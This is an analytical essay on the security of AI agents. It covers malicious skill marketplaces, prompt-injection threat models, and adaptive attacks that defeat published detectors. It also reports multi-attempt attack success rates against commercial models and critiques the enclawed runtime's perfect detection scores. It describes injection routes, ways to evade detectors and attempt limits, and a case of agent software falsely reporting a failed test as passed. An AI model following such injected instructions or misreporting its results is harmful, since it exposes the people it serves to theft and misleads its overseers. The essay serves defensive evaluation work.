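Some suppliers have also been malicious. In early 2026 the security firm Koi found that attackers had uploaded malicious skills to ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the skills installed software that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Publishing a skill required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. Koi's first audit counted 341 malicious skills out of 2,857, according to *ASTELD* (2026), and later reports put the total at 1,184. The two papers disagree about how many came from the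 most active account (677 or 354).

Researchers who scanned the marketplaces themselves also found malicious skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) reports 76 on ClawHub that were confirmed by hand, counting republished copies separately. The researchers didn't have time to review everything their scanner flagged. In *MalSkills* (2026), a detector flagged 620 of about 150,000 skills from seven registries, and reviewers confirmed that 400 were malicious. Of those, 262 were in three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

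The 400 are about 0.3% of that collection, whereas Koi's first count was 12% of ClawHub. The share depends on the registry and the date of the count. The 400 are a minimum, because nobody reviewed the skills that the detector had passed. Whatever the share, if the insurer installs a skill from one of these marketplaces, a test that assumed honest suppliers no longer covers its assistant.

The usual control is to accept only signed plugins. A signature shows who approved a plugin and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may have missed something or be malicious. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) mentions "rug pulls", in which a server changes its behaviour after gaining people's trust. Metere recommends approving one exact version of a plugin and rejecting any change to it. This works for code on the insurer's own computers, but if the tool runs on the supplier's server, the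 supplier can change what it does without changing any file at the insurer.

### Is the user's own request trustworthy?

Many defences trust the user because they need a standard for judging the agent's actions. CaMeL, for example, turns the user's request into a plan before any untrusted data can influence it. If the clerk asks for a reply to a customer, a message to a stranger isn't part of the plan, whatever the customer's email says. But if the request itself may be hostile, the runtime has no better statement of what the clerk wants.

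Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, object that phishing or a persuasive chat message can lead a user to submit an attacker's prompt. CaMeL then takes the attacker's text as the user's request and builds its plan from it. Deng et al. and Zha et al. avoid this problem by excluding social engineering, the manipulation of people, from their threat models.

Attackers do use this route, at least for ordinary malware. In the ClawHavoc campaign, fake error messages tricked users into pasting commands that installed password-stealing software, according to *ASTELD*. The attack needed the same cooperation from the user, although they pasted commands for a computer rather than prompts for an agent. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites another case, which the EU's cybersecurity service CERT-EU summarised in June 2026. A deceptive skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" tricked both developers and AI agents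 into running malicious installation steps.

Tallam and Miller propose several remedies but test none of them against attacks. The first is to screen the user's message for suspicious links, attempts to override instructions, and unusual text. This is probably the weakest, and Tallam and Miller themselves criticise keyword filters elsewhere in the paper because attackers can rephrase. Screening would also find nothing unusual in a request to send this month's renewal list to a new address.

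They would also label all text from files the user uploads, and keep labelled text from influencing irreversible actions unless someone grants an exception. This is more promising, since the runtime can trust the clerk's own words without trusting every document the clerk attaches. But it depends on the text arriving as a file. If the clerk copies a paragraph from an email into the message box, the runtime may not be able to distinguish it from text the clerk typed.

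A third proposal matches the checks to the risk. Reading open data would need only a basic check, and changes within the user's own workspace would need confirmation if they involved untrusted data. Sending an email or making a payment would need full checks and multi-factor approval, such as a password plus a code from a phone. Multi-factor approval verifies the approver's identity, but an approver who believes the attacker's story will still enter the code. For the riskiest actions, approval from a second person would therefore add more protection than a second factor.

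Finally, Tallam and Miller propose scanning what the agent tells the user. An agent that summarises a hostile document may repeat an instruction from it, and the user may then carry out that instruction or ask the agent to do so. The attacker's text then reaches the trusted channel through the agent's answer.

### Who has to keep each assumption true

The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a June brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, divides the work of securing agents among five groups. Model developers should anticipate how others will deploy their models and keep working on defences against prompt injection and poisoned memory. Deployers, such as the insurer, can run agents in sandboxes, restrict their access, monitor their behaviour and, "where appropriate", keep audit logs. Users decide what the agent may do for them, and the possible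 damage grows with the permissions they grant. Third parties, such as online shops that agents visit, may be able to detect what an agent has authority to do.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief defines a fifth group, providers of tools and runtimes, but lists no duties for them. This is surprising because the brief also warns that a compromised tool can run malicious code and inject instructions into the model's context. The precautions it describes are mostly for others to take. Some developers maintain directories of vetted tools but let users add their own, and the Forum suggests testing any tool from outside the directory in a sandbox before giving it real data.

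The deployer has to keep most of the assumptions in the table above true, because the model's developer can't stop an administrator at the insurer from editing the log, and the clerk can't validate cryptography. Metere lists what enclawed leaves to the deploying organisation, including validated cryptography, key management, identity checks, access controls in the operating system and write-once storage for the log. An insurer that installed the software without these measures would still have a hash-chained log, but it would be on the same machine as the assistant, and anyone who broke into that machine could delete the most recent records without breaking the chain.

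## What does it mean to assume a white-box adversary?

The knowledge that authors attribute to a "white-box" attacker comes in several kinds, and an attacker can have any of them without the others.

A customer who emails the insurer to steal a record may have read the runtime's source code, including the rules its detector uses to flag an email. Anyone can do this if the software is open source. The attacker may still not know the policy, because two insurers could run the same code with different rules about which records the assistant may open. An attacker with the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, can run a private copy and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. An attacker may also know what else the mailbox will contain and what the task is, for example that the clerk will ask for a reply to a renewal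 question this morning.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reserves "white-box" for access to the model's weights and internal states. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) does the same, and treats knowledge of the task as a separate question. Its black-box attacker still knows the tool descriptions, the prompt templates and the rest of the agent's design. Chu's survey instead uses "white-box" for full access. Narisetty and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the policy and the deployed defence, and regard a gradient-based attack as a further, stronger test.

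A vendor could therefore truthfully report that its detector withstood a white-box adversary, even if that adversary had read only the code. A customer might assume that the result also covers attackers who have the weights, although nobody had tested the detector against them.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing about military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Many people have to use a cipher, so its design tends to leak, and a design is much harder to replace than a key. Security engineers now apply the same principle to systems in general, holding that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. Nasr et al. and Hofer et al. both cite Kerckhoffs when they describe what their attackers know.

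The principle allows secrets that work like keys, so the insurer may keep its signing keys secret, but it shouldn't rely on its detector's design staying secret. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls again, MELON flags them as the result of an injection. This relies on the attacker not knowing about the substitute request. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker made no use of MELON's design and 95% when the attacker knew it fully. Secrecy would thus have stopped about a fifth of the attacks, but attackers can learn the design from the paper that describes MELON.

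A defence that has a real key can also fail. Data Sentinel, another defence in the study, hides a secret key in a test instruction and treats an input as safe if the model still repeats the key. Nasr and colleagues bypassed it in every case they tried, apparently without needing the key.

A defender who accepts Kerckhoffs's principle has to make a claim about inputs that someone chose with knowledge of the defence. This is a claim about the worst case. Let $A$ be the set of all inputs that the threat model lets the attacker write, and let $s(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ succeeds against the defended agent. A static benchmark measures the average of $s$ over a fixed test set $T$, while the white-box claim concerns the largest value of $s$ anywhere in $A$:

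$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T} s(x) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \max_{x \in A} s(x)$$

Suppose the insurer's detector flags 999 of 1,000 malicious test emails and the assistant obeys the one that gets through, so the average attack success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who knows how the detector works can send that one email, or another like it, and succeed almost every time. Catching the other 999 doesn't help the insurer against this attacker, who won't send them.

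Nasr and colleagues also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power. Ciphers rely on attackers having limited computing power too, but breaking a good one would take more than anyone has. A defence that can be broken in a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors doesn't offer comparable protection.

### Declaring a white-box adversary and testing against one

It is easy to assume in a threat model that the attacker knows the defence, but testing a defence against such an attacker takes much longer, because someone has to use that knowledge to attack the system, learn from the failures and try again. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the headline results for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model, such as CaMeL and Progent, come from static benchmarks, whose attacks were older than the defences. Some of the designers also attacked their own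 systems, but nobody has yet put this whole class of defences through a standard adaptive test.

Rassul and Rashid (2026) partly assumed a white-box adversary when they tested *AgentShield*. Their detector plants fake tools and fake credentials that an honest agent has no reason to touch, and checks tool arguments against lists of approved values. They wrote 48 attacks for three levels of knowledge, from an attacker who knows only that some defence exists to one who knows all of its layers. They report that no attack evaded detection on the two commercial models. However, attacks succeeded on only one of those models, where AgentShield detected all 43. That result is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. On two open models, 5 of 17 and 2 of 24 successful attacks evaded detection.

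These attackers knew the defence but couldn't adapt to it, because the list of attacks was fixed before the test began. Rassul and Rashid also argue that gradient-based attacks don't apply to AgentShield, since it monitors which tools the agent calls and not the model's internals. This argument seems wrong for agents built on open models. Hofer and colleagues used gradients to make such an agent carry out specific tool calls and succeeded in about 24% of runs.

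A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence can fail, but an unsuccessful one doesn't prove that it can't, as with Anderson's military break-in teams. Nasr and colleagues write that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### What happened when attackers adapted

Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, some meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers attacked each one with whatever seemed most likely to work, choosing from automated searches, trained attacker models and human contestants. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve.

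Two defences that use the prompt to direct the model's attention to trusted text let through as few as 1% of attacks in a static benchmark, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four stand-alone detectors, and 71% of the time against the fourth. Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these rates, because they tested each defence roughly as its designers had. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

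They also ran a competition with over 500 participants, who had only limited information about the systems they were attacking. On a subset of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one contestant succeeded in every case.

Newer models are much harder to attack. Some recent versions of Gemini and Claude fall to less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Dziemian and colleagues' public competition. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tested whether this meant the problem was solved. The attacker was a group of cooperating AI agents that could query the target model up to 320 times per scenario and see its responses, but didn't have its weights. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood the first 150 queries in 87% of 100 scenarios and all 320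 in 66%. Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood the first 150 in 34% and all 320 in 10%, and three open-weight models ended at 1%.

These rates describe models under unusual conditions. The attacker's goal was always a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure after the user had booked a tutor. A model that would do this might still refuse to steal data, so the rates may overstate the danger from openly harmful instructions. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker could combine several harmless-looking steps into a harmful one. They also switched off the protections Google places around its Gemini models. In a separate experiment with those protections on, attackers broke the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. Without them, that model had resisted in only 1% of scenarios, but the attacker, the scenarios and the number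 of queries all differed, so we can't tell how much the protections helped.

The attacker's strength mattered a lot. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker Gemini models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario through 150 queries, so a team with only those attackers could have published a perfect score. The attacker's knowledge mattered too. When attacked by a copy of itself, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 73% of scenarios if its written reasoning was hidden from the attacker and in 61% if the attacker could read it.

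### Defences and models that held up

Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with an adaptive attack, meaning one written with Progent's design in mind. Non-adaptive attacks succeeded in 25.8% of test cases without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded in 2.6%. Progent's designers had reported success rates between 0.5% and 4.2% for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger model.

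This is encouraging, but the test was small. It used one model with 7 billion parameters, a fraction of the size of leading models, and eight user tasks in each of three applications. In one application no attack worked even without a defence, so the comparison depends on the other two. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template that nobody revised when it failed. It did worse than the standard attack, which is a sign that it was weak, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use the standard attack and succeed 4.2% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools for agents, acknowledge that the low success rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The agent also completed fewer of its tasks under attack with Progent (27.1%) than without it (45.2%).

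Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, report an even better result. They put three secrets in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker, posing as the user, try to extract them over hundreds of rounds. Five of the defences they tested eventually gave way, the first after 39 rounds and the last after 277. An output filter, ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. (The six runs they describe, at 5,000 attacks each, would come to 30,000.)

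The zero is less impressive than it looks because the scoring, like the filter, searched for exact text from the system prompt, so it could hardly have recorded a leak that the filter missed. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a paraphrased or encoded secret would escape both. The attacker was also black-box, so the study didn't test the filter against someone who set out to beat it. The study does show that prompts can't stop code outside the model from applying its rule. The insurer would still need a rule that covers every form in which a customer's address might leak, which is much harder than matching a password.

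Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, also found that short tests can mislead. A defence that repeats the security rules at both ends of the prompt leaked in 0.4% of cases over 25 rounds, and none of the leaks was serious. The rate was 3.8% over 277 rounds, and the worst leak was almost complete.

Access to the weights has so far helped attackers less than one might expect. On a model with 4 billion parameters, Hofer and colleagues found that a gradient-based attack succeeded in 24.1% of runs, while a search that only queried the model succeeded in 45.2%. In one comparison, replacing the gradients with random choices worked about as well. When they tried attacks that had worked on this model against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, fewer than 2% succeeded. The query-only search had a 4.7% success rate against GPT-5, though it succeeded at least once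 on 30% of the pairs of user task and attacker goal.

Kurakin and colleagues cite this study as showing that such attacks are less effective on larger and more recent models, which goes somewhat beyond the experiment. Hofer and colleagues computed gradients only on 4-billion-parameter models and tested the larger models with attacks developed elsewhere. Nobody in the study had the weights of GPT-5, so the result shows that attacks transfer badly, but not what someone with those weights could do. An attacker with the weights can also run the query-only search, so having the weights can't make the best available attack worse. But a developer who runs one gradient-based attack and calls the evaluation white-box may have run an easier test than a determined black-box attack would be.

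### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$. If the attempts are independent, all $k$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 100$, this comes to 63%, so a defence that stops 99% of attempts will probably fail at least once against someone who sends a hundred emails.

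By the same formula, 320 independent attempts per scenario would break 34% of scenarios even if each attempt had only a 0.13% chance of success. This is how a model in the Google DeepMind test can fall to fewer than 1% of attempts and still fail a third of the scenarios.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate how often attackers succeed. Some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, which makes the formula overestimate. Suppose an attack works half the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts success in over 99% of scenarios after 100 attempts. The true figure is about 10%, because more attempts don't help in the other nine. Attackers who learn from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the Google DeepMind test, the attacker succeeded in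 13 scenarios in the first 150 queries and 21 more in the next 170, which suggests, though the numbers are small, that it improved as it went along.

Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. The best-known early example is Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. (The match with the 63% above is a coincidence.) The Decoder attributes these rates to a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, but Narisetty and colleagues attribute them to adaptive tests on coding tasks, so it isn't clear how much the attacker could learn between attempts. For Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical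 interface, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With extra safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%.

By July 2026 the rates were much lower. TechFeed gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on its indirect prompt injection benchmark.

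| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | What the formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

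The measured rate is below the prediction in every row, and the gap is widest after many attempts. We would expect this if some scenarios are far harder to attack than others.

The 63% success rate for persistent attackers against Opus 4.5 isn't comparable to the 2% rate against Opus 5, because the first is for a hundred attempts and the second for fifteen. Anthropic had also switched to a new benchmark, developed with Gray Swan and two government institutes, because its models were close to the best possible score on the old one. The fair comparison is between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, where the rate fell by more than half. The new benchmark draws on a set of 1,130 attacks, so it probably measures the effect of persistence better than the effect of adapting attacks to a particular model.

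OpenAI's rates come from a different test with different attacks, so they can't be compared with Anthropic's. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker, and on 3.77% of indirect ones. The gap between Sol's two rates is more informative for the insurer, because the main risk to its assistant is indirect attacks in strangers' emails.

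### Do white-box tests overstate real attackers?

A stranger who writes to the insurer doesn't see the assistant's reasoning, doesn't know what the clerk will ask, and may not find out whether an attempt failed. Attackers in research studies often know more. Nasr and colleagues gave their automated search the detectors' confidence scores after each attempt. Hofer and colleagues found that attacks work less well when the attacker knows less. Attacks from a small open model mostly failed on leading models, and an attack developed without knowledge of the task never worked on GPT-5 in a type of application that was new to it. An insurer that expected 95% of attacks to succeed because one study had reported that rate would be badly wrong.

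But much of the missing information is easy to get. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke are publicly available, so an attacker can practise on their own copies. If the insurer bought its assistant from a vendor, an attacker might be able to buy the same one. The contestants who broke every scenario also started with little information.

The objection holds for estimates of how often attacks will succeed, but not for claims that a defence is secure. To estimate next year's losses, the insurer needs success rates for the kinds of attacker it actually faces, and even a developer's published rates don't supply those. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages are shares of test attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use. But if a vendor promises that its detector can't be bypassed, one person who has read the code and bypasses it refutes the promise.

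Insurers can also limit the number of attempts, for instance by blocking a sender after a few flagged emails. This works against an attacker who wants one particular insurer's records. An attacker who would accept any company's records can instead send one email to each of a thousand companies that use the same assistant, so no company sees more than one attempt. At a success rate of 0.2%, the attack would succeed against two of the companies on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

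## What did one runtime's perfect detection score measure?

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can run commands, read and write files, fetch web pages and send messages in its user's name. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a non-profit foundation now looks after the project, with sponsors including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft. Alfredo Metere built enclawed from a copy of OpenClaw's code, adding controls for regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals. There is a free open-source version of enclawed and a proprietary one.

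Metere's May 2026 paper, *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, compared OpenClaw with enclawed. The open-source version of enclawed detected every attack in four categories, F1 to F4, with no false alarms, and OpenClaw detected none. Metere concluded that OpenClaw and similar runtimes are obsolete. I see no reason to doubt the counts, but they measure something narrower than the category names suggest.

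### Comparing changes with records

The four categories are ways in which $D$, the changes the agent really made, can differ from $S$, the changes logged as successful. Both are multisets, meaning lists in which an entry can appear more than once and the order doesn't matter. Each entry consists of a capability, which is a type of action such as publishing or paying, and a target, such as a file or an address. The log is accurate in this sense if $D = S$, or in other words if

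$$D(c,t) = S(c,t) \quad \text{for every capability } c \text{ and target } t$$

where $D(c,t)$ and $S(c,t)$ count how often each pair appears. Suppose the insurance assistant sends two emails to a customer called Ana and one to a customer called Ben, and logs all three. The counts are 2 and 1 on both sides, so the check passes. Each failure mode makes the counts differ:

| Failure mode | Example | Count in $D$ | Count in $S$ |
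|---|---|---|---|
| F1, gate bypass | The assistant emails Ana twice, but one email skips the approval gate and the log | Ana: 2 | Ana: 1 |
| F2, audit forgery | The assistant emails Ana once, but the log claims two emails | Ana: 1 | Ana: 2 |
| F3, silent failure | An approved change to Ana's file fails halfway, and the log marks it as failed | Ana's file: 1 | Ana's file: 0 |
| F4, wrong target | The runtime approves an email to Ana, but it goes to Ben | Ben: 1 | Ana: 1 |

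Records of failed actions don't count towards $S$, so F3 leaves a change without a matching record and the check reports it as F1. The check can also report F4 when two separate things went wrong. An unlogged email to Ben and a forged record of an email to Ana would produce the same counts as the last row. The check detects a problem in both cases, but an investigator shouldn't rely on the label it gives.

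Sixteen days later, *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) gave F3 a different meaning. In this version, the log records an action as successful although nothing happened, so the extra entry is in $S$ and the fault looks like F2. The check would catch both versions of F3, even though they are opposite faults.

The check also needs a reliable source for $D$. For files on its own disk, a runtime can compare the contents before and after. For email, the insurer would need something like the mail server's record of what it sent. If $D$ came from the same part of the runtime that writes the log, one bug could corrupt both lists in the same way, and they would still match.

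### The test and its results

Metere's main test used 1,600 samples generated from templates, half of them attacks and half harmless. Each category had 200 attacks, spread over two chat services, Discord and Telegram. Metere ran every sample through OpenClaw and both versions of enclawed. Both enclawed versions blocked all 800 attacks and let through all 800 harmless samples, for a recall of 1.000. OpenClaw blocked nothing, so its recall was 0.000.

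A second run used 80,000 samples from the same templates, and the recall figures didn't change. The proprietary version also has a monitor for unusual behaviour. With the monitor on, this version blocked all 40,000 attacks but also 37,787 of the 40,000 harmless samples. Metere explains that the monitor treats very rapid requests as suspicious and that the test ran far faster than normal use. This is plausible, and the paper reports the false alarms openly. These false alarms also show why recall should be reported with a false-positive rate, since a detector that blocks nearly everything can have a recall of 1.000.

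In a third test, ten language models wrote the attacks. Recall was again 1.000 for enclawed and 0.000 for OpenClaw, but this time the scores depend heavily on which samples count as attacks.

### Why OpenClaw scored zero

For each sample, the test gave OpenClaw's command-line program a message to send and a recipient. A trial mode stopped the program just before anything left the computer. If OpenClaw would have sent an attack message, Metere counted a miss.

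OpenClaw had no component that inspected outgoing messages for this sort of content or compared its actions with a log, so it sent whatever it received. An ordinary email program would have scored zero for the same reason. Metere describes the zero as holding "by construction". The paper also reports searching 14,419 OpenClaw source files and the documentation for seven components that enclawed has, including the comparison of $D$ with $S$, and finding none of them. Given that result, running 80,000 samples adds no information about OpenClaw.

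The test didn't measure the protections OpenClaw does have. OpenClaw's security page lists several, including a pairing code that unknown senders must enter before talking to the agent, and separate sessions for separate conversations. These restrict who can reach the agent and what one conversation can reveal to another. Metere's test started later, with a message ready to send, and left out the model that would normally decide what to send.

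The two projects also have different threat models. OpenClaw's documentation assumes one trusted operator per installation and advises people who don't trust each other to use separate installations. Under that assumption, someone who can type a send command directly into the program is the trusted operator. Metere assumes an attacker who may control even the operator's prompts.

None of this makes OpenClaw safe. Its security page lists audit logging and the detection of injection attempts as goals, which supports Metere's finding that they were missing. That should worry an insurer that has to account for everything its assistant did. OpenClaw's documentation is also inconsistent about whether commands need approval. The security page says OpenClaw denies commands outside an approved list by default and asks the user, while the trust model says commands run without approval prompts by default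 for a single trusted operator.

Metere searched the code as it was around May. The documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) has pages called "Policy as code" and "Provenance", so some of the findings may be out of date.

Metere also argues that other runtimes without these protections must score zero, because OpenClaw is the strongest of them. Metere tested no other runtime of this kind. The argument works for any runtime that has no detector, but someone has to read each runtime's code to find out whether it has one.

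### What the samples for each category contained

The definitions of F1 to F4 are about actions and records. Most of the test was about the text of messages.

| Category | Definition | Attack sample in the test | What blocked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | A change without a record | A chat message with wording typical of prompt injection | Text patterns |
| F2 | A record without a change | A forged record added to the log | The comparison of $D$ with $S$ |
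| F3 | A change that failed halfway | A chat message containing something that looks like a password or access key | Text patterns |
| F4 | A change to the wrong target | A chat message containing contact details and claiming to be in the wrong channel | Text patterns |

The paper's methods section describes F1, F3 and F4 as attacks on content and F2 as an attack on behaviour. Its list of reasons for blocking is consistent with this split. The comparison fired on all 200 F2 samples in the main test, and text patterns accounted for every block in the other three categories.

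Suppose a bug lets the insurance assistant send an ordinary renewal letter without logging it. This is F1, and the comparison should catch it if $D$ includes the letter. But the text patterns behind the score for F1 would not match the letter. They might match a suspicious email that a customer forwards to warn the insurer, even though nothing has bypassed the gate.

The F1 samples have some connection to the definition, since an attacker might use injected text to get around the gate. I can't see one for F3, because a message that leaks a password doesn't involve an action that failed halfway. The F4 samples were worded as messages in the wrong channel, but the test had chosen that channel as their target. If enclawed had delivered one and logged it correctly, $D$ and $S$ would have matched.

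F2 is the only category whose test matches its definition, and even there the test was easy. The test program wrote both lists itself, adding a record to $S$ but nothing to $D$ for an attack, and an entry to both for a harmless sample. enclawed only had to detect that one list had a record the other lacked. This confirms that the comparison works as programmed, but not that the runtime can find out what really happened.

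The later Metere paper has a better test of the comparison. A program created up to 200 files, had two to eight agents act on them, and in most runs inserted a fault halfway through. It then computed $D$ by comparing the files before and after. Each of the four failure modes was tested in 5,400 runs, and another 5,400 runs had no fault. The comparison caught all 21,600 faults and raised no false alarms.

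This fills much of the gap that the first paper left. Still, each fault made $D$ and $S$ differ by design, and the program could see every file, so only a programming error could have caused a miss. Metere calls the check "mechanical" within its limits, which seems right. The insurer would find such faults harder to detect, because much of what its assistant changes is on other people's computers.

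An independent source of evidence can help detect false reports. In an experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), software around a coding agent reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the record. A separate check of the sandbox's log of requests to the operating system flagged all 11 runs with the false report and none of the 14 control runs. The sample was small, but the evidence came from outside the software that had made the false report.

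Metere later ran a test in which a model did read planted instructions and act on them. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) extended enclawed to supercomputers, where agents start large computing jobs. Following planted instructions, sixteen agents tried to start 24 jobs. enclawed refused all 24 and allowed all 108 legitimate jobs. It compared each command with a policy, so the wording of the planted instructions made no difference. Those instructions were fixed in advance, and 24 attempts are few, but the test measured what the gate is supposed to do.

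### Templates made from the detector's own list

The attack templates for F1, F3 and F4 came from the same list of patterns that enclawed uses to detect attacks, so every sample built from them contained something on the list. This is like testing a spam filter only on emails that contain a phrase from its blocklist. Missing one would mean the filter is broken, but a perfect score doesn't measure how well it catches other spam.

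Metere makes the same point, calling a perfect score here "a coverage claim, not a generalisation claim". The second run of 80,000 samples makes us more certain about messages from these templates, and about how rarely the detector blocks the harmless ones, but the attacks still come from the detector's list.

The threat model is much more demanding than this test, because it gives the attacker the source code, including the list of patterns. An attacker who had read the list would try to write messages that avoid the patterns. The test messages are generated from templates that use the list to produce matches, so they are nearly the opposite of what that attacker would send.

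### Which model-written samples counted as attacks

The third test was meant to check whether enclawed also catches attacks that its author didn't write. Metere asked ten language models for up to 200 attack samples in each category. Many refused, and Llama 3.2 3B refused every request for F1, F3 and F4. If a model apologises instead of writing an attack, delivering the apology isn't a missed attack, so Metere needed a way to exclude such samples.

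The rule was that a sample counted as an attack if enclawed blocked it or if it matched a second, wider set of patterns. If $B$ is the set of samples requested as attacks that enclawed blocked, and $W$ is the set that matched the wider patterns, then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B|}{|B \cup W|}$$

This removes the refusals, but it also removes any real attack that neither set of patterns recognises, so those attacks can't lower the score. In the F3 test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 200 samples, of which 76 counted as attacks. enclawed blocked all 76, for a recall of 1.000. The score would have been the same whether the other 124 were refusals, harmless text or attacks that both sets missed.

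The attacks also came from fewer models than the total of ten suggests. Some models ran into usage limits, and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no usable attacks. Only four models wrote at least ten F3 samples that counted, all of them small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the other categories, five or six models reached ten.

Metere then added patterns to enclawed's catalogue and ran the F3 test again with these four models:

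| Model | Blocked per 100 samples, before | Blocked per 100 samples, after | Reported recall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 61 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 55 | 60 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82 | 84 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5 | 90 | 1.000 |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the detector went from blocking 38 of 100 samples to blocking 61, but its recall stayed at 1.000 because it was calculated as 38 out of 38 and then 61 out of 61. So we can't use this recall score to tell which version is better or whether there is still room for improvement.

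The second run used newly written samples, so the new patterns may not explain the whole increase. The differences for the other three models are small enough that they could be chance, but the rise from 38 to 61 is too large for that. It seems likely that before the change, roughly a fifth of this model's samples contained strings that Metere later decided the detector should block, and that enclawed delivered them while its recall was 1.000. Some of these strings were only placeholders that nobody could have used as a key, so this doesn't mean a fifth of real passwords would have leaked.

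Metere argues that these samples were gaps in coverage, not missed attacks, and that there were no misses to correct. I don't find this convincing, because an insurer whose assistant sends out a password has the same problem whichever term we use. Elsewhere the paper says that improving the detector starts when someone can "observe a miss" in the results, which is the more natural wording.

The later Metere paper reports a rerun of the ten-model test with both ways of counting. The models produced 4,816 samples labelled as attacks, and open-source enclawed blocked 76.3% of them. When Metere counted only the samples that contained a recognisable fault, recall was 1.000. The 76.3% is probably too low because the samples include refusals and other harmless text, and the 1.000 is probably too high for the reason above. To find the true rate, someone would have to read the 1,140 or so samples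 that enclawed let through, or a random selection of them, and decide which were attacks.

### Metere's defence and commercial interest

Metere anticipated several of these objections. Metere states that the templates test only coverage, and offers the ten-model test as evidence that the result generalises. Metere also reports fixing the wider set of patterns before adding to enclawed's catalogue and not changing that set afterwards, so that nobody could improve the score by adjusting both together.

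Fixing the wider set was sensible, but the paper's account of it is inconsistent. Metere first says that the wider set already included everything in the expanded catalogue, so the denominator couldn't change. Elsewhere, Metere says that the newly blocked samples had matched neither set before, and entered the denominator because enclawed now blocked them. The second statement fits the reported results better, because if the first were true, any such samples in the earlier run would have counted as misses and recall would have been below 1.000.

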